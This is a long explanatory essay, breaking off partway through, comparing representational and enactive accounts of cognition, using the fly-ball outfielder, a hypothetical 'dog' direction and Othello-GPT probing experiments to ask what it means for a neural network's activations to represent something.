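# Representational and enactive accounts of cognition, and what each implies for interpreting neural networks

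## Two ways to explain an intelligent system

Representational and enactive accounts of cognition are two families of explanation in cognitive science. A representational account explains an intelligent system by internal states that stand for things, such as a memory of a face or an inner map of a town. An enactive account explains it by the system's organisation and its continuing interaction with an environment. Proponents of the two have disagreed since the early 1990s, mostly about human and animal minds. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, because researchers who study the inside of a trained network usually call what they find there representations, and enactivists have reasons to doubt that the term applies.

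### The outfielder

A baseball outfielder stands some 75 metres from the batter and has a few seconds to reach the place where a fly ball will land. On one account, the player's brain feeds the ball's initial direction, speed and angle into an inner model of how projectiles move to predict the landing point, and the player then runs there. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, attribute this proposal to work by Saxberg in the 1980s and reject it.

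The rival account, which goes back to a 1968 paper by Chapman, relies on a fact of geometry instead of a landing point. Suppose a ball is on course to land where the player stands. At time t its height is gt(T − t)/2, where g is gravity and T is the total time in the air, and its horizontal distance from the player is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. The tangent of the angle at which the player looks up is height divided by distance. The (T − t) cancels, leaving gt/(2v), which grows at a constant rate.

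A ball is hit from 40 metres away and stays up for 3.5 seconds, with no air resistance. If it is coming straight to the player, the tangent of its elevation angle is 0.43 after one second, 0.86 after two and 1.29 after three. If it will land three metres behind the player, the figures are 0.44, 0.95 and 2.34, and its image speeds up. If it will land three metres in front, they are 0.42, 0.78 and 0.89, and the image slows down. A player who backs up when the image speeds up and comes forward when it slows will reach the landing spot without calculating where it is. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

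Successful catches look much alike on either account, so Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, included balls that flew along physically impossible paths. According to Brown University (2010), twelve varsity baseball and softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran after the computer-generated balls. The players kept running forward or back to cancel the optical acceleration. This counted against prediction, and also against a third proposal, that players run so that the ball's image traces a straight line. Wilson and Golonka argue that the shape of the run also rules prediction out, because a player who knew the landing point would run straight to it, but outfielders typically follow a curve.

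Other work suggests that conclusion is premature. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated a catcher that has an internal model of the ball's flight and chooses the movements that best balance effort against the chance of a catch. As long as it could keep the ball in view, this catcher ran in a curve and obeyed the optical rules about as closely as people do. When the ball flew too far for it to reach by running backwards, it turned away, sprinted, and relied on its prediction, and the optical rules no longer described its movement. The simulation shows that a catcher can fit the optical rules and still have an internal model, though it cannot establish how people catch.

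Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, then distinguished the accounts in people by making gravity in a virtual world ten per cent stronger or weaker than on Earth. Participants' paths shifted with gravity in a way that the optical rule could not reproduce, even with extra adjustable parameters. A model that keeps re-estimating the landing point and the time left, from the changing image plus an assumed value for gravity, matched the paths much better. Under normal gravity, as in the experiment of Fink and his co-authors, the two models are almost indistinguishable. The sample was small (eleven people, after one exclusion), and the researchers do not insist that the brain represents gravity; they lean towards treating it as a constraint that describes the environment. Still, the evidence now seems to favour a prediction that the player revises at every step, which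 differs from both Saxberg's one-off calculation and a pure optical rule.

The outfielder example illustrates two kinds of explanation, whatever outfielders actually do. The predictive explanation depends on a representation, an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Philosophers call the state itself the vehicle (here, a pattern of neural firing) and what it represents the content (here, a spot on the grass). They still disagree about what ties a vehicle to its content. The optical explanation depends on a loop in which running changes the image of the ball and the changed image alters the running. Cognitive scientists call two systems coupled when each continuously affects how the other changes.

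Wilson and Golonka allow that solutions like this loop sometimes need internal control structures, and a player who follows the optical rule must have some brain activity that varies with the ball's apparent acceleration. But that activity responds to something the player can currently see. A player who predicted the landing point would need something internal to stand in for it, because the ball has not landed yet.

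### From symbols to patterns of activation

Representationalism has been the dominant approach in philosophy and cognitive science since the middle of the twentieth century, according to *Introduction* (Dołęga, Roelofs and Schlicht, 2018), which opens a journal issue on the dispute between representational and enactive accounts. In the traditional representationalist picture, thinking comes between perception and action. The senses deliver input, the brain turns it into states that represent the world, and those states guide what the body does.

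The American philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the strictest version of this view in the 1970s. His computational theory of mind holds that mental processes are computations over inner symbols, much as in a digital computer. A symbol is a discrete token that combines with others by explicit rules. The tokens for "dog", "bites" and "man" make different thoughts in different orders, and the rules depend only on the tokens and their arrangement. An outfielder who worked this way would have a token for the ball's speed, a token for its angle, and a rule that computes a location from the two.

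In the 1980s the connectionists offered a different kind of machine, the artificial neural network, and today's AI systems run on later versions of it. A network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is called the unit's activation. With inputs of 0.5 and 2 and weights of 4 and −0.5, for example, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1.

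The weights begin as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output falls from the target, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a great many adjustments the network does its task, and the engineers usually fix the weights, so that only the activations change from one input to the next. The engineers choose the inputs, the target and the arrangement of layers, but nobody decides what the numbers in the middle layers should mean.

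Connectionism rejected Fodor's symbols but kept representation. In a connectionist network, a pattern of activation across many units may stand for a dog, without any single unit having to do so, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Yet Dołęga and colleagues point out that most successful models of this kind still place cognition in the stages between perception and action, where the system stores and transforms information about external objects.

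Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, adopted the word "representation" along with the method. One reason is that engineers once designed by hand the features that a vision program should look for, whereas a deep network learns them in training, with early layers often responding to edges and later ones to larger shapes. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, in their much-cited 2015 review of the field in *Nature*, presented the automatic discovery of representations from raw data as the point of the method. A more practical reason is that an engineer can take the activations near the end of a network trained on one set of images, use them as the input to a different task, and get good results. Many practitioners call those numbers a representation of the image and mean only that they are useful.

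That habit mixes two claims. The first is that a pattern of activation may be informative to an engineer who knows what to look for. The second, which the term "latent representation" usually suggests, is that the pattern functions as a representation within the network itself.

### Enactivism and its relatives

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enactive" in *The Embodied Mind* in 1991. *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* (Thompson, 2025) repeats their original definition of cognition as the enactment of a world and a mind together through a history of action, "not the representation of a pregiven world by a pregiven mind". They were arguing against the whole picture of a mind and a finished world that exist separately and are connected by inner representations.

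When Thompson writes about enacting a world, he means by "world" a creature's surroundings as they appear and matter to it, not the universe that physicists describe. Colour was a main example in the 1991 book. Animal species differ so widely in their colour perception that, on his view, there is no set of colours that exists independently of all perceivers and that each species represents more or less accurately.

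Enactivists have since divided, and the divisions matter a good deal once the subject is a machine.

Autopoietic enactivists base their account of cognition on life. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Varela coined "autopoiesis" for the way a living thing produces itself, as when a cell's chemical reactions make the membrane and components that keep those reactions going. Several of these enactivists dislike the label "autopoietic", because they think self-production as first defined is not enough for cognition. The tradition's broader term is "autonomy", which means an organisation whose processes produce and maintain one another and so sustain the system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* explains that these enactivists also base norms on autonomy. A creature that must keep itself going can do well or badly, so things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. A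 network whose weights sit fixed on a server does not produce or maintain itself, so however well it performs, it would seem not to be a cognitive system on the autopoietic view.

Sensorimotor enactivism, which the philosopher Alva Noë developed with Kevin O'Regan and others, starts from perception. It holds that to see is to have a practical grasp of how stimulation changes as you move. For example, the stimulation stays the same as your eyes move along a straight line but changes as they move along a curve, and what counts as straight for a perceiver depends on that pattern. The theory suggests that you could perceive things differently when you move yourself than when you are moved in exactly the same way. Thompson cites experiments by Wexler and van Boxtel in which people did judge depth and shape differently in the two conditions. A critic can ask whether this practical grasp is itself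 something the brain represents.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's radical enactivism rejects mental representation most outright. They hold that basic cognition, including perception, action and even forms of imagining and remembering, doesn't involve processing mental representations. Dołęga and colleagues summarise the view as holding that representation arises only with distinctively human capacities, such as language and the social practices around it. This exception makes language models a difficult case, because they learn from text produced by those practices.

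Ecological psychology and enactivism are often grouped together. Ecological psychology, founded by James Gibson, inspired much of the optical account of the outfielder. Gibson held that light reaching a moving animal already contains stable patterns, which the animal can pick up directly, without inner reconstruction. The animal also perceives affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer to a body of a certain kind. For example, a flat surface at knee height affords sitting to an adult human. According to Thompson, Gibson and the enactivists disagree about where the patterns come from. Gibson considers them properties of the light that movement only reveals, whereas sensorimotor enactivists think the perceiver's own activity helps to make them what they are.

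Dynamical cognitive science is better thought of as a method. Its practitioners describe behaviour with equations of change and study the paths and stable states that the equations produce. In their best-known case, infants who have found a toy several times at place A watch an adult hide it at place B, then reach for A again. The usual explanation was that the infants had an immature concept of an object. Esther Thelen and her colleagues built a model with no object concept, in which the trace of earlier reaches competes with the new visual cue. Wilson and Golonka report that the model reproduces the error, and that infants make it even when there is no hidden toy. Enactivists will welcome this, but the model does contain a field of activation in which a peak marks where the arm will go, and calling that peak a representation is consistent with the mathematics.

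Some philosophers have tried to reconcile the two accounts. Andy Clark proposed action-oriented representations, inner states that both describe part of the world and prescribe a response to it. Dołęga and colleagues also suspect that many of the disagreements come from different explanatory interests, with enactivists studying the large-scale fit between organism and environment and representationalists studying the mechanisms that make flexible behaviour possible. If they are right, a division of labour could resolve much of the dispute. Radical enactivists would not accept that, because their claim is about what the mechanisms do.

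### What a researcher finds inside

A trained network is well suited to the representationalist's kind of inquiry. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation, which they cannot do with any brain, but these numbers are unlabeled. Post-hoc analysis is the study of a network's internals after training, to explain what it has learned. In mechanistic interpretability, its most ambitious branch, researchers try to describe the network's computation in terms that a person can follow, by identifying which patterns of activation carry which information and how the weights turn one pattern into the next.

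An engineer could train a network to steer a simulated outfielder. The network receives the image of the ball, outputs running speed and direction, and learns to catch nearly everything. A researcher might then train a probe, a small additional model that tries to predict the landing point from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the researcher might shift the activations so that the probe's prediction moves five metres to the left, and watch whether the runner goes left. Or the researcher might find that the activations predict the landing point no better than the current image does, and that the network mostly responds to optical acceleration. An experimenter can therefore test directly which of the two explanations of the human outfielder fits the artificial one.

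Enactivists have so far written more about how to build AI than about how to interpret it. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, argue that most of the field, from rule-based programs to large language models, has treated cognition as internal processing cut off from embodied interaction. They consider reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, closer to enactivism, but they deny that the two are equivalent. Researchers can't use these arguments to interpret a successful probe.

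Suppose the probe finds a landing point and the runner does go left. A representationalist will say that the network has an inner stand-in for the place where the ball will fall, and uses it. An autopoietic enactivist can reply that the network has no stake in the catch, and that its inner workings are not evidence about minds. A radical enactivist can accept every measurement but deny that a number is about the landing point just because it varies with it. But the researcher did find something that changed where the runner went, which leaves open the question of what it was if cognition is not inner representation.

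## What makes an internal state a representation

The dispute over the activations that sent the simulated outfielder to the left is about what, if anything, they represent. A pattern of activation is at most a vehicle for content, and one can describe the vehicle completely without mentioning the content, just as a chemist could describe every spot of ink on a map of Toronto without knowing it was a map. If the pattern represents the landing point, something beyond the pattern must make it represent that.

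It isn't obvious what the vehicles are in a neural network. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one network may contain several kinds of vehicle, in several formats. A common candidate is a direction. A layer of a thousand units produces a thousand numbers for every picture, and a direction is a fixed set of weights used to add those numbers into a single score. The direction is active when the score passes some threshold.

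Suppose that a direction in an image network is active on 95% of dog pictures, 10% of fox pictures and nothing else, and that it is active exactly when a coarse fur texture is visible. The direction might represent dogs, dogs and foxes, or only the texture, though a researcher would probably label it "dog".

### Information, use and error

According to most theories, an internal state is a representation only if it carries information about what it represents, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

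A state carries information about something if the two are statistically dependent. In a set of 1,000 dogs and 1,000 foxes, the direction is active on 950 dogs and 100 foxes, so when it is active the picture is about 90% likely to show a dog. The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, knowing whether the direction is active reduces uncertainty about the animal from 1 bit to 0.38 bits, so the mutual information is 0.62 bits. But the result depends on the set of pictures as well as on the network. With 100 dogs and 900 foxes, the same direction would be active on 95 dogs and 90 foxes, so the odds that an active direction meant a dog would be close to even.

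Carrying information is also too common to be what makes a state a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that if it were enough, your heart rate would represent your level of excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Mutual information is symmetrical, too, as Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models*. If a direction in a network carries information about dogs, dogs carry just as much information about the direction, but nobody thinks that dogs represent it.

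Requiring use excludes most of these cases. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that is useful for a task, information in a format that later stages could use, and information that those stages do use. The signal leaving the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process it much further before that information is easy to read off. A rat in a maze may have a readable record of the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find the cheese. A state could also be both useful and readable but have no effect on what the animal does.

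A theory that appeals only to information can't account for error. A person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image may reach to the left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet its states carry as much information about the object's position as before, because a perfect reversal loses none. The dog direction raises a related difficulty, because whether it is wrong depends on what it represents. If it represents dogs, it is wrong when it is active on a fox. If it represents dogs and foxes, it is wrong when it is inactive on the other 90% of foxes. If it represents the fur, it has made no mistake.

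### Ramsey's demand

Even if the direction carries information and later layers use it, the philosopher William Ramsey would still ask what anyone gains by calling it a representation. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, he argued that a theory has to explain how a state serves as a representation within the system, a demand he named the job description challenge. The current in a doorbell wire, for example, varies reliably with whether someone is pressing the button, and the bell depends on it, but saying that the current represents a visitor doesn't help explain how the doorbell works. Ramsey thought that many of the "detectors" in neuroscience and connectionism were relays of this kind. He thought that an inner map or model did meet the demand, because a system can consult it in place of the thing itself. By 2017, in a passage that Yetman quotes, he was complaining that the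 representational theory of mind was turning into a theory of whatever is causally relevant to processing, "an utterly vacuous outlook".

One good reason to call an internal state a representation is that doing so helps explain robust behaviour. Yetman borrows the case of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A physiologist could explain each success in terms of nerves and muscles, but the explanation would be different every time, whereas the squirrel's goal and its sense of the layout explain them all. Similarly, a picture of a spaniel in snow and one of a greyhound on a sofa have few pixels in common, and the arithmetic that leads from each to the label "dog" differs in almost every number. If a single claim about one direction in the network's activation space covers both pictures and predicts what the network will do with new ones, then calling that direction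 a representation helps explain the network's behaviour. This doesn't settle what the direction represents, though, since a claim about fur might cover the same pictures.

### What fixes the content

Informational theories try to derive a state's content from the statistics. Fred Dretske gave the strictest definition of information. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, it is certain to be so. In the evenly mixed set, an active direction makes a dog only about 90% likely, so it does not carry the information that the picture shows a dog. It does make it certain that the picture shows a dog or a fox, so the strict standard favours "dog or fox" as the content, and an active direction is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem,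 because any apparent error can be removed by adding another "or" to the content. Dretske's solution was to consider only what the state indicated by the end of the learning period. If the training pictures included dogs but no foxes, an active direction indicated a dog every time, and its later responses to foxes are errors. But it also indicated coarse fur every time, so this solution does not settle whether the direction represents dogs or coarse fur.

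Jerry Fodor had a different solution. Painted mules may cause someone to think "zebra", but only because zebras do, whereas zebras would cause the thought even if painted mules didn't. The thought is therefore about zebras. By this test, the direction doesn't seem to represent foxes if they activate it only because training on dogs produced it. But dogs activate it only because of their fur, and a cushion with the right texture would activate it just as well, so the test seems to imply that the direction represents fur rather than dogs.

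Teleosemantic theories add a condition about the state's history. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because indicating that thing helped it get selected, by evolution or by learning. The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines the two approaches. On his theory, representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in processes that serve a function stabilised by selection or learning.

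Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network the right kind of history. They concede that mutations are random while training adjusts every weight to reduce error, but they doubt that this difference matters, because both processes give a clear sense of what the system is supposed to do. If they are right, the content of the dog direction depends on the training task. In a network trained to label dogs, training kept the weights behind the direction because they helped the network label dogs correctly, so activity on a fox is an error. In a network trained to pick out the dog family, which includes foxes, the same behaviour would be correct on the 10% and wrong on the rest.

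Teleosemanticists disagree about whether the direction represents dogs or the fur texture. Karen Neander focused on what produces a state. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and she held that the states represent those objects, even though toads benefit because the objects are often flies. On her approach, the direction probably represents the fur texture, and a network that labels a fox "dog" makes its mistake at a later step. Ruth Millikan focused on what uses the state. The network's later layers turn an active direction into the label "dog", and they succeed only if there is a dog, so on her approach the direction represents dogs.

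Structural theories explain representation by the relations among states. A map represents a city because distances on the paper match distances on the ground, and a network might represent kinds of animal because the directions for similar animals lie close together in its activation space. A single direction has no such structure, so researchers have to compare it with others. If the direction for dogs lies closest to that for wolves, then foxes, and furthest from that for cats, the arrangement matches how closely the animals are related, but it may equally match how similar their coats are.

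*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that correspondences between two sets of things are trivially easy to find, and that a correspondence can contribute to content only when it is accompanied by the right causes and history.

Some of the evidence for structure in language models is still striking. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names. The examples all came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, against about 13% by chance. The figure was 36% when the experimenters rotated the colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between the colours. This is indirect evidence about the model's internal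 states, since the experimenters only prompted it. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Abdou and colleagues examined the internal states of text-only models and found a partial match between the arrangement of colour terms and the way people perceive colours.

### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, the radical enactivists, think that all these theories fail for the same reason. Their argument, which they call the hard problem of content, goes roughly like this:

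1. A state has content only if there is some way the world would have to be for the state to be true or accurate.
2. What scientists can find in basic cognition, without assuming content from the start, is covariation, in which an inner state changes reliably with some feature of the world.
3. Covariation is not content. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings are neither true nor false.
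4. Nothing else available in basic cognition, including biological function, turns covariation into content.
5. So basic cognition has no content, and since representations must have content, it does not involve representations.

Many representationalists accept the first three premises. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), for example, treats information as always true but representations as possibly false. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

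On teleosemantic accounts, function explains how a state can be in error, which covariation alone cannot explain. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges, and on this view evolution selected them for doing so. A neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed to perform its function because its response doesn't match the world. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can direct a creature's responses towards particular things, but they deny that this gives its inner states content that could be true or false. A heart that stops beating has also failed to perform its function, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. Selection also can't distinguish between descriptions that apply to the same things. If small dark moving things near toads were nearly always flies, the evolutionary history of toads doesn't show whether their inner states are about flies, food or small dark things.

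The comparison with the heart seems weak, because a heart can pump blood without matching anything, whereas detecting edges requires a match. The toad is a better objection, and it also applies to the dog direction, but it may prove less than Hutto and Myin need. If nothing determines whether the direction represents dogs or coarse fur, but it definitely doesn't represent trucks, a teleosemanticist can say that its content is coarse-grained rather than absent. The remaining question is whether a failure to match counts as falsehood, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle that.

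Another response is to look for processes that are hard to explain without representations. Artiga (2026) writes that eliminativists such as Hutto and Myin have forced representationalists to better justify positing representations. He explains the recent interest in structural representation this way, since it is meant to pick out such processes.

Frances Egan separates the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the everyday content that theorists assign to it. The mechanism really computes the function, and the states involved are real. The everyday content is a gloss that the theorist chooses to show how the computation helps with the task under study. In the dog example, the network really computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. "Dog" is a good gloss for someone studying how the network sorts photographs of pets, but "coarse fur" would be better if a textile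 museum used the same network to sort coats. On this view, the direction has no single true content for either gloss to describe.

Egan's position fits what many engineers do, and it would make choosing between "dog" and "fur" much less urgent. But if content is only a gloss, it can't make the network behave as it does. Hutto and Myin could accept most of what Egan says about mechanisms and conclude that she has conceded their point. A representationalist can reply that some glosses predict far better than others, and that this needs explaining. For example, "truck" would be a useless gloss for the dog direction, no matter who was using the network.

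### Criteria for a trained network

Researchers who study networks can't wait for this dispute to end, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests that they don't need to. She takes the conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into tests. Harding splits the network at some layer. The earlier part converts each input into a list of activations, and the later part converts the list into an output. Her vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across all the inputs in a task, because a single list, like a single message, carries information only relative to a way of decoding it. The pattern represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

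- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property. Harding counts this as met when a probe can predict the property from the activations on inputs that it did not see in training.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform the task. If an intervention removes the information and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, performance should get worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to lead the later layers to treat an input as having the property when it does not.

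The last criterion is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines a language model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. This could be true only if the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a network that must determine whether two pairs of items have the same relation (same or different). An internal variable tracks whether two faces have the same expression, and the rest of the network needs its value to give the right answer. In one case, the network treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong label. The paper says it is natural to call this misrepresentation, and suggests that it may help explain the wrong label.

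Harding's criteria are practical because they are relative to a task the researcher chooses. She does not offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions, and they won't always single out one content. The dog direction could meet all three criteria for "dog" if the task is to label dogs. But it could also carry information about fur that the network uses, and if fur and dogs almost always appear together in the test pictures, it will be very hard to remove one kind of information without the other. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) still adopt the criteria in their account of what interpretability is for. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has close counterparts to the information and use criteria, adds coherence and uniformity because it is about beliefs, and drops misrepresentation as redundant.

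Yetman drops it as well, for a different reason. On his view, accuracy alone does not explain success, nor inaccuracy failure, because the outcome also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who holds a good map upside down will reliably get lost, even though they have the same map as someone who holds it properly and reliably arrives. He offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

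Yetman mainly argues against the claim that a language model is only a vast look-up table of memorised patterns. He relies on Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Even when they left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, 99.98% of the network's moves on ordinary test games were legal. A table could not supply moves for positions it had never contained. Yetman does not claim that behaviour alone proves representation. A driver who reaches a new school may have a map or may have tried every street, and telling the equivalent cases apart in a network requires examining its internal states.

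Goldstein and Levinstein examine the internals of language models and argue that the models represent the world. Probes on Othello-GPT classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters edited the activations to change the state of a square, the network's moves changed to fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein claim that language models also meet the structural and teleosemantic conditions and Fodor's requirement that representations take part in something like ordinary reasoning.

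Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the evidence is mixed. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT works out its moves with thousands of narrow rules, and language models have failed simple variants of a logic puzzle about what other people know. They also admit that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions to a degree. Their conclusion that language models do so to a much greater degree is plausible, but it makes representation a matter of degree. Someone who takes Ramsey's demand seriously will want to know how fully a system must meet the conditions before calling its states representations explains anything.

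Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, thinks it is trivial that networks have representations if "representation" means an internal state with a function. He asks whether a network represents its subject in the way that a scientific model does, and how finely. In a simple linear regression, nearly every variable corresponds to something in the world. A lattice gas model simulates fluid flow with points on a grid, and it gets the overall flow right even though its parts correspond to nothing in a real fluid. Duede argues that the inputs and outputs of a deep network do stand for things, but that the evidence does not justify a general belief that its inner units and weights do. He would treat networks as highly idealised models, like the lattice gas.

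This is compatible with finding one direction that represents dogs, but it counts against assuming that the rest of the layer divides up in the same way. Duede warns that many interpretability methods seem to assume this. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also treats networks as scientific models and reaches another deflationary answer. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have defined, and does not directly represent the world.

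### The vector grounding problem

Ruyant's answer points to a special difficulty with language models, which receive only text, whereas an image network receives light patterns that dogs caused. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything in themselves. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition contains only more unknown characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same question applies to language models, even though they compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than symbols. Their vector grounding problem is whether a model's internal states and outputs are about anything beyond patterns in text, independently of how human readers interpret them.

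Adding cameras does not obviously help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's states for words would have rich links to its states for sights and movements. But these links would only connect representations to each other, and would not explain how any of them comes to be about the world. They argue that this requires referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents.

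Their solution uses the same ingredients as the theories of content above. The first is a causal link that carries information. A language model's link to the world runs through the people who wrote its training text, but people also rely on indirect links. Most have never been near enriched uranium and can talk about it because others have told them about it. The second is a history that gives the model's states a function involving the world. Predicting the next word gives them a function that involves only text. But developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, and raters reward truthfulness, among other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states that survive this training because they help produce true answers acquire a function that depends on how the world is, so such a model misrepresents the world when it produces a falsehood.

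A critic could object that raters reward answers they believe to be true, so the states have the function of producing answers that raters will accept. The dog and fur example raises the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a representational function does not require accuracy, since prey animals often flee from predators that are not there. Errors in the selection history therefore don't rule out a representational function, but this reply leaves open which function that history selected.

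*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding would achieve if it is not meant as evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do distinguish grounding from understanding, and they make no claims about minds. Grounding would at least make it correct for someone interpreting a network to say that some of its states represent uranium and not just the word "uranium". Harding points out that grounding would not show which features of the world a particular model represents, so researchers would still need criteria like hers.

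Enactivists will object most to the conclusion that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model attached to a robot gains no new ability to refer just because another part of the machine moves. They give more weight to recent robot models trained on images, language and movement together, because some internal states in those models persist through training by helping actions succeed. Interaction matters in these cases only because it selects those states. Radical enactivists also face a difficulty, since they trace content to language and shared practices, and raters who correct a model's false statements are doing something like teaching it a practice. They could reply that the model is a product of the practice and does not take part in it.

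The same post raises the possibility that the contents of a network's representations are partly or wholly alien, because its training and its measure of success are so unlike ours. In that case, the dog direction may represent none of the three candidates. It could represent whatever feature shared by 95% of the dogs and 10% of the foxes helped the network reduce its error, and English may have no word for that feature.

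## How researchers read representations out of a network

Researchers usually search for a representation by starting with a property that has a name, such as whether a ball will land to a runner's left or right. They guess that a network keeps track of this property, then test the guess on the network's activations.

### Probing and intervention

Suppose one layer of the network that steers the simulated outfielder has only two units. The researcher runs the network on thousands of fly balls and records the pair of activations h and the side where each ball lands. Choosing h picks out a candidate vehicle, and choosing the landing side commits the researcher to one description of its content. If balls that land on the left nearly always leave the bat towards the left, the later steps may not separate landing side from initial direction, just as they could not separate dogs from fur.

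Next the researcher trains a probe on the recordings, keeping the network's own weights fixed. A common kind calculates softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of recorded activations, W is a table of weights with one row for each answer, and b is a list of constants that can raise the scores of common answers. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose training produces weights of 1 and −1 for "left", weights of −1 and 1 for "right", and constants of zero. If a ball produces activations of 3 and 1, the score for "left" is 2 and the score for "right" is −2, so the probe gives "left" a probability of 98%.

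If the probe is accurate on balls it did not see in training, the activations carry information about the landing side. The probe is linear, so it only adds up weighted activations. The next layer of the network begins with the same kind of sum, so that layer could easily use the information. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own and can recover information that a weighted sum cannot, but it may then be doing some of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the information.

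The researcher tests whether the network uses this information by changing h and letting the rest of the network run. The probe's weights give the direction of the change from "left" to "right", which lowers the first activation and raises the second. Adding 2 × (−1, 1) to (3, 1) gives (1, 3), and the probe's probability for "right" is now 98%. If later layers use these activations as the probe does, the runner should go right, even though the ball in the image is still heading left. If the runner goes left anyway, the probe has probably found information that the network carries at that layer but does not use there.

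A successful edit also bears on misrepresentation, because it shows that later layers can act on a value that is false of the input. But the experimenter put that value there. Stronger evidence would be a case where, without any edit, the ball went left but the probe read "right" and the runner ran right.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of this procedure is on Othello-GPT, the small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't state what colour any disc is later in the game, and you have to replay the moves to find out.

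In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and used them to train an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. For each item in a sequence, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer updates by adding to its numbers. Attention heads copy information forward from earlier items. In this model, each item was a move and each list had 512 numbers. The vocabulary had 60 entries, one for every square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. The network was trained to predict the next move, and because the moves were random, it had no strategy to learn.

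On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of games between human experts, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

Li and his co-authors then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network with random weights, so training seemed to have added very little. The 1.7% error that Goldstein and Levinstein cite came from nonlinear probes at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26% on the untrained network. The probe is equally powerful in both cases, so the improvement has to come from something the network learned. The researchers concluded that the network had an essentially nonlinear representation of the board.

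To find out whether the network used it, they edited the board one square at a time. They picked a disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. So they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

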